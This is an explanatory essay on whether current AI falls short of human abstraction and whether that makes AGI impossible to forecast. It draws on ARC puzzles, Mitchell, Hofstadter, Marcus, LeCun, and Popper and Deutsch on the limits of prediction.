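# Is AI abstraction so far from human abstraction that AGI cannot be forecast?

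## What abstraction is, and the two claims in the question

Abstraction is the ability to pick out what several cases have in common, ignore the rest, and use the common part on a new case. A child who has met a few dogs uses it to recognise an unfamiliar breed, and a judge uses it to apply an old precedent to a new kind of contract. Giving machines this ability has been a goal of artificial intelligence (AI) from the start. In 1955, when John McCarthy and colleagues proposed the summer workshop that gave the field its name, one of their aims was to make machines form abstractions and concepts.

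Researchers disagree about how far the field has come since. Some think that current AI still lacks the human ability to abstract and that nobody knows how to supply it. They conclude that any date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human intelligence, is a guess. Others think incremental progress is already closing the gap. Much of this dispute depends on what people mean by "abstraction" and "AGI".

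### Abstraction and analogy

In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that image-recognition software could label a photo of the Golden Gate as a bridge, but that people do much more with the idea. They understand ant bridges, the bridge of a nose, a bridge loan and bridging the gender gap, and they can use a leg to make a bridge from a couch to a coffee table. These examples share the idea of something that joins two sides across a gap, but not the steel, water or traffic.

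Analogy is seeing that two situations share a structure of relations although their details differ. In Mitchell's account, it is the process that drives abstraction. In the psychologist Dedre Gentner's more exact theory, people mainly pair up the relations between objects and mostly ignore the objects' attributes. For example, when people compare the solar system with an early model of the atom, they pair "the planet revolves around the sun" with "the electron revolves around the nucleus" and ignore the sun's yellowness.

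The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invented a miniature version using strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to? The natural answer is pqrt. For ppqqrrss it is ppqqrrtt, which requires treating each pair of letters as one letter. The string xyz is harder, because z has no successor. One elegant answer is to work backwards from the other end of the alphabet and replace the first letter with its predecessor, giving wyz. Hofstadter calls this kind of reinterpretation "conceptual slippage", and Mitchell regards it as close to the core of abstraction.

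### Core knowledge

Finding a pattern in a scene requires first dividing the scene into things. Tests of abstraction therefore have to assume some starting knowledge, and many draw on core knowledge, the psychologists' term for the basic notions people have very early in life. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, described four core knowledge systems, for objects, agents, number and geometry, and said there might be a fifth. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, lists six, adding places and social beings. In Spelke's view, these systems work from birth, run automatically and unconsciously, and exist in many other animals.

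Much of the evidence comes from timing how long infants look at things. Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod with its middle hidden behind a block. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters took the block away to reveal either one whole rod or two pieces with a gap between them. If the visible ends had moved back and forth together, the infants looked longer at the broken rod, as though they had expected a whole one. If the rod had stayed still, they looked at both equally. So four-month-olds already seem to assume that parts that move together belong to one object.

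The AI researcher François Chollet built a test on this foundation. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later renamed ARC-AGI-1, a set of 1,000 puzzles that assume only a few basic notions. The puzzles assume solvers know that objects hold together, persist when something covers them, and affect each other by contact. They also assume solvers can count, compare and sort quantities up to about ten, and understand lines, symmetry, rotation, and being inside or outside. Chollet also listed goal-directedness, but doubted that solvers strictly need it. The puzzles contain no words or learned symbols, not even arrows. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report of a later contest on these puzzles, children typically acquire all the necessary notions before the age of four.

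This restriction is meant to make the comparison between a person and a program fair. If both start from the same few ideas, neither can win by knowing more. Chollet conceded that psychologists have not settled which ideas are innate, and that ARC might capture them badly.

### A puzzle with more than one answer

Each ARC task shows the solver usually about three pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. The solver receives a test input and must build the whole output grid, including choosing its height and width. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet allowed three attempts and told the solver only whether each was right or wrong. All the tasks differ, and Chollet kept some of them private so that neither a program nor its developer could prepare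 for them.

Take a small puzzle in this format, with two example pairs. The digits stand for colours and 0 is an empty cell.

```
EXAMPLE 1                 EXAMPLE 2                 TEST
input       output        input       output        input
2 2 0 0 0   0 0 0 0 0     0 4 0 0 0   0 0 0 0 0     9 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 5 5   0 0 0 5 5     0 0 0 0 1   0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 5 5   0 0 0 5 5     0 0 0 0 1   0 0 0 0 0     0 3 3 3 0
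0 0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0 0     7 7 7 0 0   7 7 7 0 0     0 3 0 0 0
0 3 0 0 0   0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 6 6
```

Most people would probably settle on "keep the largest object and erase the others". That rule fits both examples, and it would still work on a bigger grid or with other colours or shapes. But "keep the colour with the highest number" also fits both examples, by accident, since 5 is higher than 2 and 3, and 7 is higher than 4 and 1. On the test grid, the largest-object rule keeps the four 3s, while the highest-number rule keeps the lone 9 in the corner.

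Someone looking at coloured squares could not think of the highest-number rule, because colours have no numbers. A language model could, because it usually receives the grid as digits. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The intended rule in one puzzle was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test.

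A solver could answer the puzzle above correctly without having any notion of a largest object. The rule "keep the most common colour" also fits both examples, and it gives the right output on the test grid because each colour there happens to form a single object.

Finding a rule that works within one task is therefore different from recognising one concept across many tasks. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) presents a test of the second ability. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten simple puzzles for each concept and three test grids per puzzle. In one puzzle on sameness, the solver has to keep only the objects with matching shapes, and in another, the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line splits the grid, and the solver has to copy both halves if they are identical but only the left half if they are not.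 A rule that solves one of these puzzles by accident is unlikely to solve the rest, so a solver that gets nearly all of them right probably has the concept.

Psychologists distinguish performance, the score on a test, from competence, the general ability the test is meant to measure. Someone's performance can exceed their competence if they find a lucky shortcut, or fall below it if they have poor eyesight.

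### Language models and reasoning models

Most of the systems in this debate are large language models. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), adjusting its internal numbers after each batch to improve its predictions. They don't program in concepts such as "largest" or "inside", so if a model has them, it has them because they helped with prediction or with later training. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about whether training produces the concepts themselves or only patterns that usually accompany them.

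A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through intermediate steps before answering. On a grid puzzle, it can propose a rule, try it on the examples, and look for another if it fails. Users or developers can limit how much a model reasons, and Beger and colleagues gave two of their models about 16,000 tokens per puzzle. They also tested three models with no reasoning stage, which scored much lower.

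### What counts as AGI

How far AI still has to go depends on where the finish line is, and people put it in very different places.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Because this definition emphasises learning, a program that plays superb chess after millions of practice games gets little credit. Mastering an unfamiliar game in about as many moves as a person takes is more relevant. The newest ARC test is made of unfamiliar games, and an OpenAI model scored 99.9% on it under one set of conditions. ARC Prize still did not call the model AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended.

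Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have, including the rarest. Marcus quotes this definition, from a January 2026 interview, in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. It requires the ability to produce a new theory of physics on the scale of Einstein's and a new genre of art on the scale of Picasso's. It also requires physical skill. A system could learn every ordinary office job as quickly as a person does and still fall well short of this definition.

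Other researchers at the same company set the bar much lower. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which doesn't require founding a genre of art. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of Genewein's co-authors, separates "minimal" AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from "full" AGI, which also covers exceptional achievements. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so the choice of definition alone can move his forecast by as much as six years.

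Some people think AGI already exists. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in Nature in February 2026 that, by reasonable standards, machines are already generally intelligent; Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* has an extract. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had arrived, but he was answering a question about whether AI could build a company worth a billion dollars, and he accepted a short-lived company as enough, as Gulf News' *‘I think we’ve achieved AGI’* explains. That test measures earning power, which has little to do with abstraction.

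*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure the distance between AI and human abilities. Its standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, divided into ten equally weighted abilities drawn from a leading theory of human intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both models are now old. Between them, the score for solving novel problems on the spot, the ability closest to abstraction, rose from 0 to 7 points out of 10. Long-term memory storage stayed at 0, so by this definition it was a larger gap in GPT-5 than abstraction was.

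### The size claim and the forecast claim

The statement that AI is too far from human abstraction for anyone to forecast AGI combines two claims. The size claim is that current AI is very far from human abstraction. Mitchell made this claim in 2021, writing that no AI system was "anywhere close" to forming humanlike abstractions or analogies. The forecast claim is that nobody can at present make a grounded forecast of AGI. A large gap does not by itself make AGI's arrival time unknown, though people often conflate the two claims.

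A large gap between AI and human abstraction would not by itself make AGI impossible to forecast. Halley's Comet is about five billion kilometres away, and astronomers know that it will return in 2061. A small gap can also be hard to forecast. In 1993 the mathematician Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and one step turned out to be flawed. Very little was missing, and the repair took about a year, but beforehand nobody could say how long it would take or whether it would come at all.

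Both situations have counterparts in AI. In the January interview, Hassabis said in the same answer that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI and that AGI was five to ten years off. By October 2026, his estimate was two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Hassabis may be wrong about the dates, but one can consistently believe that the gap is large and that it is possible to estimate when it will close.

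The scores from Hendrycks and colleagues also illustrate how a gap can be small and still have no forecast date. A straight line through the two total scores reaches 100% around 2028, though two points are weak evidence of a trend. A line through the memory scores stays flat at zero, so it gives no date. A system with full marks on everything except memory would score 90%, but if nobody knew how to build the missing memory, its developers would have no basis for naming a year.

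A grounded forecast needs either a measured trend that plausibly leads to AGI or a list of the missing parts and known ways of making them. Some of the trends are solid. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gives about 1.5 times more computing per dollar, spending on it grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three. Together, these give roughly a tenfold gain a year. They find it much harder to say what abilities the extra computing will produce. The forecast claim is about those abilities, so someone can accept every figure on computing growth and still hold it.

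Researchers combine the two claims in several ways. Mitchell and others who study human concepts argue that AI still largely lacks the human ability to abstract, whatever its benchmark scores. Some sceptics argue that AGI depends on ideas nobody has had yet, and that nobody can predict when those ideas will come. Optimists reply that models keep improving on one task after another, and that AGI may not need a new idea. Chollet and ARC Prize accept that a gap remains but think that well-designed tests can measure both its size and how fast it is closing.

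## The case that human abstraction is missing from current AI

Mitchell wrote in 2021 that no AI system was close to humanlike abstraction. Several programs already scored well on tests of it, but she thought the scores were misleading. She surveyed three main kinds of program. Symbolic programs work on facts that someone has written out in logical notation. Deep learning trains a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers, on many examples. Program induction searches for a short program or rule that reproduces the examples it is given.

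### Where the good scores came from

One common test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s. The solver sees a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing and picks the figure that completes the pattern. Andrew Lovett and Kenneth Forbus built a symbolic system that solved 56 of the 60 problems in the standard version. But people had already done much of the abstracting by dividing the pictures into objects and programming in a list of features to look for, such as size, rotation, and being inside or outside.

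Neural networks learn from examples rather than from such a list, and 60 examples are far too few. David Barrett and colleagues wrote software that generated 1.2 million Raven-style problems for training. Their best network then solved 63% of new ones, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight answers. On a more varied set called RAVEN, the same type of network scored 15%, while college students scored about 84%.

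Other networks did much better on RAVEN, but Hu and colleagues found a flaw in it. The software made each wrong answer by changing one feature of the right answer. If the right answer is a large black pentagon, the wrong ones might include a small black pentagon, a large white pentagon and a large black circle. Most of the eight answers are large, most are black and most are pentagons, so a solver can find the right answer without seeing the puzzle by picking the most common size, colour and shape. Hu and colleagues trained a network on the answer choices alone, and it scored about 90%.

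Program induction produced the most humanlike result in the survey. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar handwritten character, a program by Brenden Lake and colleagues could recognise other examples and draw new ones, and human judges usually couldn't tell its drawings from people's. But it worked only for handwriting, because its building blocks were pen strokes. A related system attempted Bongard problems, in which the solver must find what separates six pictures on the left from six on the right. It found a rule for 35 of the classic 100 problems, but the shapes and relations its designers gave it covered only 39 of them.

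So either people had supplied the abstractions or the network might have used shortcuts instead. Mitchell called the whole problem "almost completely open". None of the programs she examined in detail was a large language model, which limits how far her survey applies now. Language models don't need people to write a new vocabulary for each kind of puzzle. But shortcuts are still a concern, because a model trained on an enormous amount of text has many more chances to find them.

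### The first-step fallacy

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, gave a more general reason to distrust impressive results. People have hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, borrowing a term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, called this reasoning the first-step fallacy. It assumes that AI has been moving along a continuum with general intelligence at the far end, so that any improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, similarly wrote that climbing a hill is no assurance that you will reach the sky if you keep going.

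As an argument about today's AI, it runs roughly like this:

1. Success on one task is progress towards general intelligence only if the method behind it also helps with the rest of what general intelligence requires.
2. Past successes mostly failed this condition. The expert systems of the 1980s, for example, applied rules that specialists had written down, and often failed in situations that the rules didn't cover.
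3. The obstacle has always been common sense, which for Mitchell includes the ability to abstract and to make analogies. Nobody yet knows how to give it to a machine.
4. So a new success on one task does not show that general intelligence is any nearer.

The first premise is hard to deny, and the history supports the second. But the conclusion only removes one reason to think the gap is small. Showing that the gap is large requires the third premise, which is disputed. That premise was a fair description in 2021, but anyone who thinks language models have since learned common sense from their training will reject it.

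Some first steps do lead much further. The Wright brothers' first powered flight covered 120 feet, and later planes flew much further on the same principle with better engines and wings, whereas the monkey can climb no higher than the top of the tree. So it matters whether the method behind an AI result keeps working on tasks that its developers did not have in mind, and how much new human effort each task takes.

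By that standard Deep Blue was a false step, because it could only play chess. Google DeepMind's game programs did better. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* points out that the company moved quickly from AlphaGo, which played only Go, to MuZero. MuZero used one method to learn Go, chess and video games, although it had to train afresh on each. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple code with no retraining. The same review guesses that GPT-3 had 1% of general intelligence and a chess program 0.001%, which would put GPT-3 two orders of magnitude short of general intelligence and the chess program five. Those figures are invented, and they assume the continuum that Dreyfus denied, but the review makes a good point about breadth.

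OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. Although the games are small and closed, this result makes it harder to describe AI progress as small gains that don't lead toward human abstraction.

Mitchell also warned about what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics". Researchers tend to name a test after the skill they hope it measures. By 2021 machines had outscored people on several tests with "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" in their names, and headlines announced that computers were becoming better readers than humans, though the tests covered only a narrow version of reading. People could misread a high score on a benchmark with "abstraction and reasoning" in its name in the same way.

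### Hofstadter on analogy

Mitchell's idea of what AI lacks comes largely from Hofstadter, who supervised her doctorate. In *Analogy as the Core of Cognition* (2001), Hofstadter argued that analogy is nearly all of thought rather than a special kind of reasoning, because even recognising a chair means matching it to earlier chairs that differ from it in many ways.

For Hofstadter, a concept is a package of analogies. The basic meaning of "shadow" is blocked light, but people also call the desert east of Oregon's Cascade mountains a rain shadow. The green patch under a tree after a snowfall is a snow shadow. A war leaves a shadow in a population, because people who died young had no children, and births stay low for decades. In each case, an obstacle keeps something that flows from reaching the region behind it. Hofstadter's research group, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition,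 counts even the memory of a single event as a concept, since a new situation can call it to mind by analogy.

In the 1980s Hofstadter and Mitchell built a program called Copycat to model this process on letter strings. For example, if abc changes to abd, what does srqp change to? Replacing the last letter with its successor gives srqq, but that overlooks that srqp runs backwards. One better answer swaps "successor" for "predecessor" and changes the p to an o, giving srqo. Another swaps "last" for "first" and changes the s to a t, giving trqp.

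Copycat starts with a network of concepts, such as "successor" and "group of letters". Many small routines, acting partly at random, look for relations in the strings, build groupings and break up ones that fit badly. When they find an instance of a concept, that concept becomes active and triggers more routines to look for further instances. A number called the temperature is high when the current interpretation is incoherent and falls as it improves. The higher the temperature, the more randomly the routines act. Copycat therefore describes the strings and matches them at the same time, whereas the program that implements Gentner's theory needs someone to supply the descriptions first. Copycat also has a large limitation, which Mitchell acknowledged. She and Hofstadter wrote the concepts by hand, and the program could not learn new ones.

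Hofstadter long expected machines to need hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind, and GPT-3 did not impress him. When he and David Bender asked it when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, it gave them a date. *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* quotes his conclusion that there were "no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes".

By June 2023 he had changed his mind. In a podcast interview, which *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes, Hofstadter said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might very soon be far more intelligent than people. One thing that completely surprised him was that signals in a language model travel in only one direction. He had never thought that deep thinking could come out of a network without internal loops. (There is a loop of a kind outside the network,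 because the model reads back each word it has produced before it chooses the next.)

Hofstadter's reversal weakens any appeal to authority, since his theory lies behind much of the size claim and he no longer thinks that machines are far behind. It isn't direct evidence about abstraction, because he was reacting to what the systems could do rather than to an experiment on whether they had concepts, and he said that they still made many mistakes. He also remained unsure about dates. Part of him said five years, part said twenty, and part said he had no idea. He had therefore given up something close to the size claim but still held something close to the forecast claim.

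### Generalising beyond the training data

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and badly on cases that don't. His classic example is a network trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which all end in 0.

```
TRAINING                 TEST
0010  ->  0010           1111  ->  ?
0110  ->  0110
1010  ->  1010           a person answers:      1111
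1100  ->  1100           the network answers:   1110
```

The network fails because each output digit has its own connections. The last digit was 0 in every training example, so its connections learned to produce 0 for any input. What the network learned about the other three digits doesn't help. A person learns a rule that covers any digit in any position. Marcus thinks this requires something like a variable in algebra, which a simple network does not have.

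Modern language models don't make this mistake. They use the same connections at every position in a text and can easily copy a string they have never seen. Marcus also makes the broader claim that they still fail unpredictably on problems far enough from their training data. That is harder to test, because the training data cover so much and developers rarely publish them. A sceptic can attribute a model's success to similar examples in the training data, while an optimist can blame its failures on too little data. The most informative problems are those written after the model was trained.

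Models can also get around the weakness by writing code. A one-line program that returns its input copies odd numbers as easily as even ones. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own software libraries while playing unfamiliar games. Marcus has long said that AI should combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, so he could cite this as support for his view. But if models can now write the symbols they need, the gap is smaller than the failures of a neural network working without code would suggest.

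### Predicting text and modelling the world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to what most developers train them to predict. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because the list of tokens is fixed. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable. Someone watching a car approach a junction can predict that it will turn or go straight on, but not how each leaf on the trees behind it will move.

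In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed training a network to convert each scene into a summary and then predict the next summary. The network would learn to keep what it can predict, such as a car's path, and drop what it can't, such as the movement of leaves. Deciding what to ignore is a large part of abstraction. In text, the writer has already done much of that work by choosing what to mention.

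LeCun also thinks that text leaves out most of what children learn by watching. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with roughly two megabytes a second arriving through the eyes:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. The comparison is crude, since most of what a child sees is repetitive. Children who are born blind also develop abstract concepts, so large amounts of visual data can't be essential. Mitchell makes the broader argument that many or all abstract concepts grow out of having a body. People often describe abstract things in physical terms, such as warm friendships and falling prices.

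GPT-6 Astra is evidence against the strongest version of LeCun's view. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing their mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. A system that grew out of text prediction can therefore build an abstract model of at least a small world. LeCun could answer that these games are deterministic and have no irrelevant detail to ignore, or that the ability came from later training in problem-solving. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to found a company that builds the kind of model he proposed, so his alternative will be tested in practice.

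### Who makes the claim now

On September 6, 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia responded to GPT-6 Astra by posting that AGI had arrived. Within hours, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester. A few months earlier, Marcus had written that AGI would not come this decade and that AI was not even close. But he was using Hassabis's very demanding definition of AGI, and a system could fall far short of it even if it abstracted as well as most people do.

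Mitchell's version has changed more since 2021. Her June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, opens with the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's comparison of ChatGPT to a space alien that could suddenly talk to us. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an August 2026 interview, similarly describes her view that AI is an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms and that researchers lack good methods for measuring it. This view mainly concerns how AI differs from people and leaves open how far behind it is. If the measurements are poor, nobody can be very sure that the gap is large.

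### Moving the goalposts

Critics complain that sceptics, who once pointed to chess and then to Go, keep changing the list of abilities that AI lacks. In 2018, after a DeepMind program had mastered Go, Marcus suggested charades as a game that is easy for people but would be much harder for AI. Forrester makes the same complaint about AGI itself. Marcus helped to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but now argues from ten tasks in a bet, several of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence. However, Marcus agreed those tasks with the policy researcher Miles Brundage in late 2024, before the definition came out, which weakens the charge. Forrester did publish its own criteria in August 2025, before Astra, but their first stage requires only competence within a specific domain under close supervision, which is a low bar for general intelligence.

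Sceptics answer that the tests were only ever stand-ins for the abilities. Mitchell's cautionary example in the Quanta interview is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to small, unintended movements by the questioner and failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Pfungst changed the test, but he was still testing for the same ability. Sceptics can add that the underlying goal has stayed the same, since abstraction was already on McCarthy's list in 1955.

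This is a reasonable answer, but it can turn into an excuse. If every success might be a Clever Hans effect, no result could count against the size claim. Sceptics also lose faith in tests. In Riley's (2026) interview with Mitchell, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, both had mixed feelings about an AI test they used to like. The fairest remedy is to hold sceptics to standards they set before the results came in.

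In 2021, Mitchell proposed a standard for testing abstraction. A test should include several kinds of puzzle, allow little or no practice on any of them, and require solvers to produce their own answers. People should write the puzzles, keep them hidden and change them often. Solvers should also still succeed when given irrelevant distractions, new variations on the same concept and larger examples. A high score on hidden, human-made puzzles meets a good part of this standard, but it does not show whether a model would still succeed if the puzzle changed in a way that a person would hardly notice.

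## The case that AGI cannot be dated because the needed ideas are unknown

Mitchell and Marcus argue mainly about how far AI is from human abstraction. The best-known argument that nobody can date AGI comes from the philosophy of history and doesn't depend on that distance. In the early twentieth century many people, including Marxists, believed they had found laws that showed where society was heading. The philosopher Karl Popper called this belief historicism. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), where he claimed to have refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons".

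### Popper's argument

The core of the refutation has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, that predicting the content of a discovery means making it. If someone in 1600 had predicted, in full, Newton's explanation of the tides by the moon's gravity, that person would already have had the explanation, and the discovery would have happened in 1600.

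New knowledge affects only part of history, and Popper wrote that his argument rules out predicting developments only to the extent that new knowledge influences them. The argument also allows conditional predictions about what will happen if certain conditions hold. An economist can predict that a bad harvest will raise the price of bread without knowing what anyone will discover next year.

### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

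David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, has applied Popper's philosophy to AI. When the podcaster Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, asked why the future of civilisation is unpredictable in principle, Deutsch gave the example of someone forecasting energy production in 1900. Physicists had only recently discovered radioactivity and did not know it could be a source of power, so the forecast would have left out nuclear energy. Even a forecaster who somehow knew that nuclear power was coming might have wrongly concluded that the world would stop burning fossil fuels, because nobody in 1900 could foresee the movement against nuclear power.

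Deutsch therefore separates prediction from prophecy. A prediction follows from a good explanation of how something works, as when astronomers predict the orbit of Mars, whereas someone who prophesies claims to know something that depends on knowledge nobody has yet. Deutsch told Walker that saying people will solve a problem "within X years" is prophecy.

By his standard, "a 30% chance of AGI by 2030" is as much a prophecy as "AGI by 2030". Zender quotes him in *The Unknowable Future* as saying that no good explanation can predict even the probability of such outcomes. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth because they can explain how asteroids move, but nobody has a comparable explanation of how researchers will come to understand intelligence.

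Deutsch's essay *Creative Blocks*, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, uses a different part of Popper's philosophy. Popper held that people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, not by extracting it from data. Deutsch argues that this ability to create explanations would make a program an AGI, and that nobody knows how to program it. He wrote that the field had made no progress towards it in six decades. The full essay compares hoping for AGI without understanding how it works to expecting skyscrapers to fly if they are tall enough.

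Yet Deutsch also thought that only one idea might be missing, though it would have to be one of the best ever. He argued that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the recipe for this ability must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A commenter on *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected. If intelligence requires A, B, C and D, and chimpanzees have the first three, then the step from chimpanzee to human is small, but a machine might still lack all four.

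Another commenter denied that any deep idea was missing, arguing that creativity is a search through possible solutions, guided by experience, and that making the search efficient is an engineering problem. Someone replied that this was like calling dark matter "just physics", which is true but doesn't explain what dark matter is.

Language models have not changed Deutsch's mind. In a 2025 podcast, Sana's *The beginning of infinity*, he said that they let him write perhaps twice as fast and that he hoped they would go further, but that their direction was "almost the opposite" of AGI's. He said that a sign of AGI's approach would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, not anything a machine did. Without such theoretical progress, he could not even estimate whether AGI would take a long or short time.

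But people have often built things before they could explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. Nobody had a theory that predicted what GPT-3 could do. If AGI arrived in the same way, anyone who waited for a theory before forecasting it would be too late.

According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to Deutsch in September 2025 that a language model might within a few years solve quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch would accept this as convincing evidence of AGI if the model could also explain why it chose the problem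 and how it solved it. So he thinks a machine's achievements could settle whether AGI exists, but only after it had arrived.

### A list of unsolved problems

Other people who hold the forecast claim point to several missing pieces instead of one. They argue that AGI has to wait for solutions to six problems in basic research, and that basic science keeps no timetable:

- **Hierarchical planning:** breaking a task into smaller tasks, as making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen without stepping on the cat.
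- **Continual learning:** learning all the time, as people do, instead of stopping when training ends.
- **Learning from video:** predicting what will happen next in a scene, as LeCun wants AI to do.
- **Data efficiency:** learning from a few examples. DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 human games of StarCraft II, which at ten minutes each would take 18 years to play.
- **Generalisation:** coping with things that the training data barely cover.
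- **Reliability:** being right 99.999% of the time where people are, instead of 90%.

On this view, language models have made no progress on any of the six, so AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years. Beyond that, nobody can say whether it is 30 years away or 120.

The claim that there has been no progress is no longer believable for every problem on the list. Its supporters illustrate poor generalisation with MuZero, which could play 57 Atari games but not a 58th. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games are progress on generalisation and, within a single game, on data efficiency. Continual learning supports the argument better, because Hendrycks and colleagues reported flat memory scores. One unsolved problem would be enough to delay AGI, provided that AGI requires solving it.

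The low odds for the next decade also depend on treating the problems as separate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that researchers have a 10% chance each year of solving any one of them:

One particular problem within ten years: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

All six within ten years, if they are independent: 0.65⁶ ≈ 8%

If one idea would solve all six, the chance goes back up to 65%. Something similar happened with GPT-3, which could do several tasks that had been separate research areas with separate methods.

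### Tsvi and Abram on whether present methods can produce ideas

Two researchers, Tsvi and Abram, argued over the same question in 2025. Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, asked how anyone could be confident that AGI was near. Their exchange gives Abram's probability of AGI both as about 50% by 2029 and as 60% by 2030. By AGI he meant a very powerful general intelligence that could rapidly keep improving itself.

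Tsvi's argument runs as follows:

1. General intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms.
2. A computer doesn't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel is not by default a bridge. So general intelligence is probably a long way off.
3. There is no strong evidence that researchers already have most of the ideas.
4. People should therefore be fairly uncertain about when it will come, and should spread their probability over a long period.

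Abram accepted that some ideas were missing but expected them to be easier to find. He also pointed out that, by the reasoning in the second step, bridges would be a long way off even while engineers were building them. In response to the third step, he said he could now talk to his computer as he would to a person, which seemed to him to be evidence that researchers had some of the ideas.

Tsvi replied that when a model does something impressive, people conclude that it is more intelligent than they thought, but they should also conclude that the task needed less intelligence than they thought. He wanted to see a model arrive at ideas for itself. In his view, a child works out what a chair is largely alone and learns the word afterwards, whereas a language model mostly copies the concept from people.

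Abram thought that models could already do a little of this. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and it could sometimes write the function's code. Tsvi replied that the model had merely attached a new label to concepts it already had. Abram also cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person encounters. Some of these models reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Tsvi thought this only showed that they did much worse than the best models, while Abram thought it showed that the method didn't inherently require so much data, since the budgets were small and nobody had tried the same thing on a large scale.

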